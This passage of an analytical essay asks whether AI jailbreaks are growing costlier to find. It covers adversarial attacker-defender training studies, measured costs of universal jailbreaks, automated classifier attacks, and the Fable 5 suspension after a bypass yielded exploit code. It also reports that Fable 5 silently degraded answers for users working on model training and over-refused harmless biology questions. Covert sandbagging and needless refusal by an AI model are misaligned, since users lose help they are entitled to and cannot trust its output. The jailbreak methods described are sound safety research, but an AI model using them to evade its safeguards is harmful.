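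Hall and colleagues attribute the change to the growing disadvantage of being a generalist, for both the bacteria and the viruses. Language models have rough equivalents of both disadvantages. A filter that covers more attacks tends to block more harmless requests, and some of the jailbreaks that got past Anthropic's classifiers left the attacker with a noticeably less capable model.

Unlike bacteria and viruses, defenders can read about a successful defence and copy it, and jailbreakers can plan their next attack. The experiments show that escalation can give way to fluctuation when being effective against many different opponents has a large drawback, but they don't show that this drawback will last for jailbreakers, who can share a universal jailbreak freely.

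### Training attackers and defenders together

Researchers can run a small version of the contest by training models against each other. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave an attacking model initial strategies from ten research papers and set it against a model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks. The attacking model analyzed its failed attacks and generated new ones, and the researchers retrained it on those that worked. They completed the round by training the defending model to refuse those attacks.

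In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) also updated both models, but in much shorter turns. The defender trained for 15 steps while the attacker stayed fixed, then the attacker trained for 15 steps, and so on. Half the requests were harmless, and the defender lost points for refusing them.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, left the main model unchanged and trained a guard that reads each prompt. Their attacker was a growing collection of strategies, some found in public sources and others made by varying or combining existing ones. They added a new strategy only if it succeeded often enough against a small test model.

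*Peer Pressure*, whose guard was discussed earlier, trained four attackers and four defenders at once and regularly replaced the weakest with altered copies of stronger ones. A single attacker and defender tended to get stuck on one strategy, and then both stopped learning.

| Experiment | What changed | Rounds | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Attacking model, defending model | 2 | 73% | 7% |
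| Wen and colleagues | Attacking model, defending model | 200 steps, changing sides every 15 | 36.5% | 2.3% |
| Qi and colleagues | Collection of strategies, guard | 20 | 54% | 26% |
| *Peer Pressure* | Four attackers, four guards | 1,000 in its main experiment, on computer code | 36.0% | 4.6% |

These rows measure different things. Wang and colleagues report results for their own trained attacker, with eight attempts allowed at each request. Wen and colleagues and *Peer Pressure* both used WildGuardTest, a public set of test prompts, but with different models and judges. Qi and colleagues report results for kinds of attack that they kept out of training, and their "before" guard had already trained against an early version of the attacker.

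Attack success fell in every row, but in the CHASE experiment described earlier, the attacker's raw success rate rose over three rounds of joint training.

### Whether the trained pairs settled

Two rounds are too few to show that anything has settled. Each round in the experiment by Wang and colleagues also ended with the defender's update, so the 7% was probably measured just after the defender had moved. Attack success in the two-filter game is similarly very low at that point, before attackers respond. The successful strategies changed between rounds, with fictional scenarios and role-play falling from about a quarter of them in the first to less than 5% in the second, when technical language and indirect questions became the most common.

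Wen and colleagues report that their game between an attacker and a defender stabilised. They saved versions of both at several points in training and tested them against one another on 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved early on, then had increasing difficulty finding attacks that worked. This could mean that the pair reached an equilibrium, or just that this particular attacker could not come up with new attacks. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's search depends heavily on its initial training and on how capable the model is.

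They also prove that at equilibrium the defender never gives an unsafe answer. Unlike in the two-filter example, the defender in their game reads the prompt before choosing a response and can always refuse. A defender that gave the best response to every prompt would therefore never lose. But this would require recognising every harmful request in every disguise, which is the problem safeguards already face. Wen and colleagues say that finding the exact equilibrium is generally infeasible for language models, and they approximate it with alternating training.

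Wen and colleagues keep this game close to zero-sum by rewarding the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request. Real jailbreakers rarely want such refusals, but this reward probably made the defender more useful. They also trained a defender on plain harmful requests without an opponent. On one test, jailbreaks succeeded against it 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the defender trained in the game. However, it answered only about half of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, while the defender trained in the game answered 97%. The main benefit of training against an opponent in this comparison was fewer refusals of harmless requests.

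The experiment on computer code in *Peer Pressure* provides the clearest evidence of a stable average. The attackers hid a known type of security weakness in a change to a program, and the defenders reviewed the change. The attackers' success rate against the then-current defenders was about 14%, with no upward or downward trend over 1,000 rounds.

Both sides improved during this time. The attackers' success against the original defenders rose from 19% to 37%, and the defenders' accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62% to 89%, where guessing would score 50%. A simple cycle would have brought both figures back to where they started. Because both sides were improving, their results against each other looked stable, but a defender that stopped training would have fallen steadily behind.

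This is what one would expect from the game model, because the researchers fixed the types of weakness before training began. The attackers could learn new ways to hide a weakness but could not invent a new type. *Peer Pressure* acknowledges this limit.

Qi and colleagues came closer to studying an attacker with an open-ended set of strategies. The attacker's collection grew from 50 strategies to 200 while the guard trained. The attacker with 150 strategies got past the guard from the 50-strategy stage 84% of the time, and later guards resisted earlier attackers better. With up to 60 tries per request, the full attacker succeeded on 78% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but on only 52% when the researchers stopped it from collecting strategies from public sources.

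Besides having many strategies, an attacker has to learn which ones work against a particular target and how to combine them. Picking at random from 200 strategies collected from public sources succeeded on only 25% of requests to the same model.

### Attacks from outside the training game

A defender that has trained against one attacker may have learned only that attacker's habits. Wen and colleagues found some evidence of this. Training raised their attacker's success rate against the original model from 37% to 58%. But against the defender it had trained with, the trained attacker succeeded 9% of the time, slightly less than an untrained attacker's 10.5%.

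Longer conversations were a much harder test. Wen and colleagues used a separate attacking system that could send up to three messages and had ten strategies for each of 158 harmful requests. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of the ten strategies worked. Training lowered the success rate only from 94.9% to 85.4%, although the same model's rate on WildGuardTest had fallen from 36.5% to 2.3%.

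Trying ten strategies on each request explains part of the difference, but a single strategy still worked 43% of the time after training, down from 51% before. The model withstood all ten strategies on nearly 15% of requests. If each attempt had an independent 43% chance of success, it would have done so on only 0.4%, so the model resisted attacks well on some requests and badly on others.

The results with other groups' automated attack tools fell in between. Five such tools succeeded on 44% to 75% of requests before training and on 11% to 55% afterwards.

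*Peer Pressure* did better when it changed the test, with attack success falling from 41.5% to 7.2% on 320 harmful requests kept out of training. Its main result also held up when a different model judged the answers, with 5.3% of attacks succeeding instead of 4.6%. But most of the improvement on WildGuardTest came from ordinary training on examples, which reduced attack success from 36.0% to 9.2% before the guard faced an adapting attacker. Joint training then halved that rate, and the guard refused only slightly more harmless requests.

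Qi and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests to three models that Wen and colleagues had released, and on 92% of requests to the one that Wang and colleagues had released. It had up to 60 tries at each request, but retries can't be the main explanation for these rates, because it needed fewer than three tries on average against the model that had scored 2.3%.

These were small research models without separate classifiers or account bans, so the success rates would not carry over to a commercial service. The result does show that a defender can do very well against its training partner and on a public test, then lose almost every time to an attacker with strategies that are new to it, which corresponds to adding attack C.

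The guard that Qi and colleagues trained against their growing collection let through 26% of attacks of kinds absent from both guards' training, compared with 49% for a guard trained against a fixed set of 50 strategies. But the researchers wrote those prompts in advance and did not adjust them to the guard, so an attacker who could adjust them would probably succeed more often.

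## Whether jailbreaks are getting more expensive to find

The training experiments measured how often attacks succeed, but the case for stability depends largely on how much time or money it takes to find a successful one. The evidence on this comes mainly from experts who time themselves breaking deployed models and from automated searches with a known price.

### Expert hours

AISI recorded a 40-fold rise in expert effort, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, but the comparison is between two different kinds of work. The red-teamers found and used a publicly known weakness in the older system, whereas they had to develop a new universal jailbreak for the newer one. The seven hours were therefore spent on discovery, which later attackers may not have to repeat.

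The size of the rise is also uncertain, because AISI appears to have timed only one successful search per system. If search times vary as much as the waiting times between random events, a measured ratio of 40 is consistent with a true ratio anywhere from just above 1 to more than 1,500. Expert searches may vary less. The need for a new jailbreak is also a sign of progress, whatever the exact ratio.

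Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI reports much more limited progress in other areas and for some developers. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests at AISI, gave approximate times for several comparisons:

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
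| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

The gap between topics within one model is almost as large as the gap between the two systems released six months apart. AISI does not name those two systems, so some of the 40-fold rise might reflect a difference between developers rather than a change over time. There might also have been no rise for other kinds of harm.

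AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but these figures come only from experts. They also don't measure whether a novice could use the answers. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

### Investment and capability

Davies recalls that when he started this work, some people thought smarter models would understand a situation well enough to stop giving harmful help. His team has not found that to be the main cause of improvement. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with their resistance to attacks that people devised in a public competition. More capable models resisted slightly better, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

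Greater capability can even help an attacker. If the main model understands a language that a weaker monitoring model does not, the monitor may be unable to read either side of a harmful conversation. AISI attributes the large gains to the money and effort companies put into classifiers, extra training and fixing jailbreaks. It also notes that some topics are easier to defend because they have few harmless uses, so a strict filter inconveniences fewer people.

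If investment determines how hard jailbreaks are to find, a developer can make them harder to find by investing more, without waiting for a better model. But they could also become easier to find if a developer cut its spending or released a model without its best safeguards. Davies has seen his team's attacks become more sophisticated every time defences improved, and he expects this to continue wherever attackers are determined.

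### The price of a simple search

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured cost in dollars instead of hours. They work with FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs. They collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen. The targets included the leading models of four companies in July 2026.

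The test used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and hacking threats. Half were technical requests that subject experts had reviewed, and half were openly harmful. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it worked on fewer than four. They then repeated the screening with 24 new requests. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of all 72 requests in an area.

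| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert choices | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

Experience made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the expert's choices. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. Random and expert attacks did best in the same areas, so the expert mostly found more ways to exploit the same weaknesses.

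The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker may need only one, and the first can cost more than the average. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated

cost of one jailbreak ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

and raised the result when the working combinations were close copies of one another. Ten versions of the same idea are harder to come across by chance than ten unrelated ideas. The attacker must also make enough attempts to know that the jailbreak is reliable. Their estimate allows about a hundred requests to confirm each combination that passes a quick screening.

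Cost estimates depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports an average cost of $24 per jailbreak for hacking help from Grok 4.5, and estimates the cost of finding one at $206 with quick screening and $954 without it. All these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they count only the price of using the model, not wages or accounts lost to bans. Timm and colleagues regard the figures as a way to compare models, and the models' ranking stayed the same under every assumption they tried.

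Biology was again better defended, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for it on any of the four models. But the automated grader missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks that people had identified in a separate check. If it missed successes at the same rate for every jailbreak, one that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Ten biology jailbreaks did reach that threshold on an earlier Grok model, so the grader's error rate probably depends on the jailbreak. The grader checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

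The leaderboard supports Davies's emphasis on investment. Timm and colleagues suggest that the two strongest models benefited from more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2025. Testers also found no universal jailbreaks in the companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But a newer release isn't necessarily harder to break. Grok 4.5 eliminated the ten biology jailbreaks found on Grok 4.3, but was about as vulnerable or more so in every other area.

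### What finding nothing shows

Suppose that a random combination has probability p of being a universal jailbreak for some model. The chance of finding none in 1,000 independent draws is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

so the failure to find a jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol shows, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.3% of such combinations work. This is consistent with there being none. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so it is also roughly consistent with hundreds of thousands.

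At a rate of 0.3%, a random search would need about 334 combinations on average. Timm and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to conclude that a universal jailbreak for either model would cost at least $14,200 to find. This is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the true rate were 0.3%, about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 combinations, for less than a third of that amount. The bound also depends on how many combinations the researchers tried. If they had tried twice as many and still found nothing, it would have been about twice as high, even though the models would have been no safer.

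Grader errors probably don't explain the result. In preliminary tests, people checked 100 responses from each of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and, after a second review of disputed cases, counted none as a successful jailbreak. Those were earlier models, but the grader would have to be much worse on the newer ones to miss many successes.

The 0.3% limit doesn't apply to the expert's 500 choices, because the expert did not draw them at random. It also doesn't apply to attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which Timm and colleagues left out because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against well-defended models. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave stressed that the test was deliberately easier than it could have been.

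Less than a week after the leaderboard launched, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got hacking help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The leaderboard result therefore can't mean that the model has no universal jailbreaks. It does show that attackers would have to do more than combine a few dozen known techniques at random, which was enough against two competing models.

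### When software does the searching

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for two of the strongest deployed classifiers, Anthropic's for about $330 and OpenAI's for about $210. People had spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's system with very little success. Judged by these prices alone, well-defended models would seem almost as cheap to break as the weakest ones on the leaderboard.

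Defenders can reply that the search would be hard to hide. It took about 660,000 queries against one classifier and 800,000 against the other, and AISI used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. On an ordinary account, repeated flags would probably lead to a ban. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can solve the problem and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

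Suppose a classifier flags half of 660,000 queries and the provider bans an account after 100 flags. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts. At $5 each, these would cost $16,500, or 50 times the price of the queries. The provider could raise the cost further by checking identities or recognising that the accounts belong to the same person. But an attacker who found a way to search with fewer flags, or to practise on a similar classifier elsewhere, would avoid much of this cost.

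The few hundred dollars also exclude the work of inventing the attack. AISI spent months on research and development, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help. The average cost of n jailbreaks is

(F + n × m) / n

where F is the cost of developing the tool and m is the cost of each search. If F is $100,000 and m is $300, a single jailbreak costs $100,300, but each of a thousand costs $400. Automation might therefore make little difference to a lone amateur for years, then suddenly make jailbreaks much cheaper if someone publishes a working tool. AISI withheld some details of the attack to reduce this risk, and both companies developed countermeasures.

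This possibility makes past measurements of expert hours less useful for prediction, because a figure such as seven hours of human effort reflects the tools available at the time.

### More computing power on both sides

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, 2024) studied what happens when attackers and defenders both get more computing power. They mostly used small language models adapted to classify text, such as emails as spam or not spam. Defending these models is simpler than defending a chatbot, although the safety classifiers around chatbots also classify text. They trained their models on successful attacks over several rounds and measured how much computing power an attacker then needed to succeed.

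Without such training, larger models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. On the spam task, one model was more vulnerable than another about a fiftieth of its size. But attacks succeeded steadily more often as the attacker used more computing power. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by the computing power an attack requires, also found that size alone does not consistently protect a model.

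Training on attacks helped a great deal, cutting success rates on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. But for a model of a given size, the computing A that an attacker needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time grew more slowly than the computing D that the defender spent on training. Their trend lines correspond to

A = c × D^s

with s below 1. If s were 0.5, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. If both sides increased their spending 100-fold, attacks would therefore become more successful.

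Howe and colleagues found that attackers needed more computing to overcome a given amount of defensive training in larger models. They suggest that if this trend continues, sufficiently large models could eventually take more computing to attack than to defend. That is an extrapolation from models with at most about 12 billion parameters, and it assumes that developers continue defensive training as their models grow.

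It also matters which side has to repeat its work. In this study, the attacker ran a new search for every message, while the defender's training protected against all of them. A universal jailbreak removes much of the defender's advantage, because the attacker can reuse the result of one search. However, the strongest attack in the study used the model's internal calculations, which users of a hosted model cannot see.

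Larger models were better at resisting attacks whose form had changed slightly, but no size of model reliably resisted attacks that had changed more. More computing power may therefore help defenders most against variants of familiar attacks.

### When the target is smarter than the attacker

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) focused on the difference in capability between attacker and target. They had language models try to jailbreak other language models in more than 600 pairings, using four existing methods that imitate how people write jailbreaks. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

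More capable models were better attackers, and success fell quickly once the target outscored the attacker. To describe this pattern, Panfilov and colleagues converted each score or success rate x into its logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), and fitted a line:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

The numbers 1.73 and −0.79 describe the median across targets, excluding a few that fitted poorly. The equation gives a success rate of about 31% when attacker and target are equally capable. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8%. The equation predicts that this person would succeed on about 11% of requests against a model that scored 95%, and on less than 1% against one that scored 99%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore expect people to become less effective at jailbreaking as models improve.

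This forecast fits poorly with AISI's finding that capability had little to do with resistance to human attacks. One possible explanation is that the people in AISI's competition had skills that a multiple-choice exam does not measure. Panfilov and colleagues note that their four methods do not cover everything a person might try, and that people can apply a discovery about one request to others. The leaderboard also fits poorly with a forecast based on capability alone, because ready-made combinations of techniques broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the most advanced models of 2026.

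Panfilov and colleagues also found exceptions that support AISI's emphasis on investment. Four early Llama models from Meta were far more robust than their exam scores predicted, probably because of intensive safety training. Some of that robustness may have made the models less helpful, since the Llama 2 models were known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models fit the general pattern.

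The same equation gives a less reassuring forecast for a model that has already been released. Its weights, and therefore its exam score, stay the same while attackers gain access to better open-weight models. Against a target that scores 80%, the predicted success rate is about 8% for an attacking model that scores 60%, 31% for one that scores 80%, and 65% for one that scores 90%. Specialised training might make an attacking model more dangerous than its exam score suggests.

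Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears. If an old model fails, the developer could put a classifier based on a newer model in front of it instead of retraining it, provided the old model still earns enough to justify the expense.

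## Whether each new model restarts the contest

Better attack tools gradually weaken the defences of an unchanged model, but a new release changes the contest all at once. Attackers who jailbreak the new model may get more out of it than they got from the old one, and the developer has to rebuild some of its safeguards to fit. If every release sent defenders back to the start, a good record on one model would do little to predict the next. Claude Fable 5 is a useful case because a single jailbreak led to its withdrawal three days after release.

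### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic introduced Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as more capable than any model it had made generally available. On the same day it released Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Because Fable 5 shares the underlying model, its safeguards had to prevent the public from using that ability.

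In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on this problem. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also started keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. It expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, and thought someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

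On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both models. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier described earlier.

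The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All of them could write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass was minor because it gave attackers nothing they didn't already have.

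The available account of the government's concern comes from Anthropic, which says the letter gave no details and officials described their evidence only verbally. The order would have let American users keep access if Anthropic had been able to tell them apart from foreign users, so officials may have worried mainly about foreign hackers. But they may have chosen export controls only because those were the quickest legal power available.

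Anthropic objected to recalling a model from hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, arguing that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases if applied to every company. That is true if every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, as Anthropic believes. A short pause is easier to defend, because officials who have just heard of a bypass may not know how narrow it is. But Anthropic had already compared the result with other public models by the day of the order, and the suspension still lasted nearly three weeks.

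### What outsiders could confirm

In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier writes that the restriction meant to stop Fable 5 from creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Anthropic agrees that a bypass existed but differs with Schneier on what the restriction was for. Anthropic intended it to block dangerous help that people could not get elsewhere, and maintains that the Amazon researchers obtained no such help.

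A reader's comment under Schneier's post credits Pliny the Liberator, who publishes jailbreaks online under that name, with exposing Fable 5's weaknesses. The comment is much weaker evidence than the Amazon report. Judging its claim would require knowing whether the jailbroken answers were correct, how many attempts they took, and whether a weaker model would have given them anyway.

The bypass is the best-established fact in the episode because Anthropic admitted it against its own interest. The reassuring claims are less well supported. Anthropic is the source for the tests on weaker models, the new classifier's success rate of over 99%, and the account that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reportedly found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*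 repeats several of these points from Anthropic's announcement, so it is not independent confirmation. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in July gives the reassuring claims some independent support.

Anthropic's classification of the bypass as minor also depends on how one reads its own rules. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block, and the demonstration code seems to belong there. The bypass can still be minor if weaker models could write the same code, but then it is minor because Fable 5 added no capability, not because of the kind of task. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't want companies to make this sort of judgement alone about their own products.

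The bypass is consistent with the testing before release, because the testers reported finding no universal jailbreak and the one the Amazon researchers found was narrow. But it shows how quickly outsiders can add to what testers know. If one in 10,000 of 100 million users spent an hour trying to get past the safeguards, they would spend 10,000 hours in total. This is roughly as much as the whole testing effort or more, although most of them would be less skilled than the testers.

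Anthropic fixed this jailbreak quickly despite considering it almost harmless. The fix was necessary for good relations with the government, or at least helped them, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic would fix a more serious jailbreak that nobody had reported.

### What a wider safety margin buys

A provider widens the safety margin by lowering the threshold score at which its classifier blocks a request. Suppose the scores of harmless requests about hacking follow a bell curve centered on 0, the scores of harmful ones follow a bell curve centered on 4, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 2, the classifier blocks 2.3% of the harmless requests and misses 2.3% of the harmful ones. With the threshold at 1, it blocks 15.9% of the harmless requests and misses 0.13% of the harmful ones.

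The wider margin also helps against weak jailbreaks. If a jailbreak makes every harmful request look one point less dangerous, 15.9% of them get past the threshold of 2, but only 2.3% get past the threshold of 1. The margin hardly matters against a jailbreak that takes off four points, because harmful requests then look just like harmless ones. About 98% of them get past the threshold of 2, and 84% get past the threshold of 1.

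Anthropic similarly distinguishes three grades of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak lets through a request that the classifier would have blocked only because of the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak is the most serious grade. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin for hacking requests than it gave any earlier model, and it classes every jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

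This caused problems for ordinary users and outside testers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives the question "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A wide margin can therefore make a model safer while making it harder for outsiders to measure its capabilities.

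### Why safeguards loosen again

Users notice false positives immediately and complain about them, while the harm from a loose filter is rare and may take months to appear. Providers therefore face constant pressure to loosen their safeguards, which can lead to quick changes. At launch, Fable 5 gave worse answers to people who asked for help training advanced language models, without telling them. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic dropped this policy within days of the backlash and began openly passing such requests to Opus 4.8.

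The biology classifier changed more slowly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious person significant help unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic knew that the block would frustrate legitimate users, but waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

Harmful and useful biology are also hard to tell apart. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research.

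Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the version released on 7 August reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

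Whether an update like this increases risk depends on how the provider achieves it. In the bell-curve example, moving the threshold from 1 back to 2 blocks far fewer harmless requests but lets through about 17 times as many harmful ones. If the provider instead trains a better classifier, which gives harmful requests an average score of 5, it can use a threshold of 2 and still let through only 0.13% of them.

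Anthropic presents its update mainly as a better classifier, although its diagram also shows the boundary moving to let more requests through. It gives a figure for the drop in fallbacks, but for harmful requests and dual-use research it says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger". An attacker who disguises a dangerous request as a medical question might have a better chance than before, so the update warrants new red-teaming even if the average miss rate stayed the same.

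Safeguards also differ between users. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several of its models with safeguards that allow more biology work. A verified account is therefore more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, and the risk depends partly on how well Anthropic checks people's identities and work.

A blocked request usually still gets an answer from another model. In July, Anthropic passed blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8, and in August it passed blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Blocking helps only to the extent that the second model is less capable or refuses. If a provider upgrades the second model, attackers may get more from requests that the classifier still blocks.

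The definition of a harmful request can also change. Anthropic treats finding software flaws as high-risk when other widely available models cannot find them, and as low-risk when they can. Once competitors' widely available models can find the same flaws, Anthropic may allow a request that it blocked a year earlier. The number of jailbreaks would then fall, even if attackers and safeguards had not changed, because fewer answers would count as harmful.

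Someone who repeated the same attacks on Fable 5 in June, July and August could therefore have found three different success rates. Outsiders may not be able to predict the jump caused by a change of settings from earlier data, but the provider chooses when to make the change and can test it first. This makes a change of settings easier to manage than the discovery of a new kind of attack.

### How companies rate a jailbreak

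The dispute over Fable 5 showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks. It runs from CJS-0, for purely informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below.

The score depends on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack a jailbreak works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public and zero if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential.

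Anthropic adds the four scores together. If each point stands for multiplying the danger by some factor, adding points amounts to multiplying the dangers, since

log(a × b × c × d) = log a + log b + log c + log d

If each point tripled the seriousness, for instance, a jailbreak that gained two points for discoverability after someone posted it online would become nine times as serious. Adding points gives the wrong result when the capability gain is zero, because a jailbreak that adds no capability should total zero however easy it is to use. Anthropic therefore stops scoring in that case and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

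Anthropic may raise the calculated level but not lower it. It may raise the level if, for example, a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair is possible soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others. The ban on lowering the level makes it harder to play down a jailbreak after scoring, but a company could still do so by giving it low scores.

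In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar scale. It scores each of four properties from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the lowest and highest scores roughly as follows:

| Property | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as much help as the model would give without safeguards |
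| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of hacking |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual guidance from an expert | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum groups the first pair of properties as severity and the second pair as likelihood, then adds the two to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how low or high the rating can go. The Forum advises against relying on the scale yet. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the Forum plans to test the scale on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December.

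Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with systems that software companies already use. CVSS rates the severity of a software flaw, and EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it. The jailbreak scales combine severity and likelihood of exploitation in one rating. This is convenient for deciding what to repair first, but two jailbreaks with the same rating may need different responses. A very damaging jailbreak that only its finder knows about leaves time for a careful repair, while a less damaging one on a popular forum may already be in use.

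Both scales measure capability gain against the tools available at the time of assessment, so the Log4Shell jailbreak described earlier would score zero today. A jailbreak can also become more severe if someone publishes it. Ratings therefore need regular updates, and an average of old ratings would be a poor estimate of current risk.

### What the next jailbreak is worth

The value of a jailbreak to an attacker depends on the gap between what the jailbroken model can do and what public tools can do at the time. If C is the model's capability and B(t) is that of the best public tools, the gain is

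G(t) = max(0, C − B(t))

For a released model, C stays roughly constant while B(t) rises, so the gain shrinks and eventually reaches zero. A more capable model raises C, which makes the next jailbreak more valuable.

Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months, and each one is six months ahead of public tools at release. An attacker who can always jailbreak the newest model has a lead over public tools that shrinks from six months to three before the next release returns it to six, for an average of 4.5 months. This pattern can repeat forever, so new models do not by themselves make the risk rise or fall over time. The average lead rises only if each new model starts further ahead than the last, or if public tools take longer to catch up.

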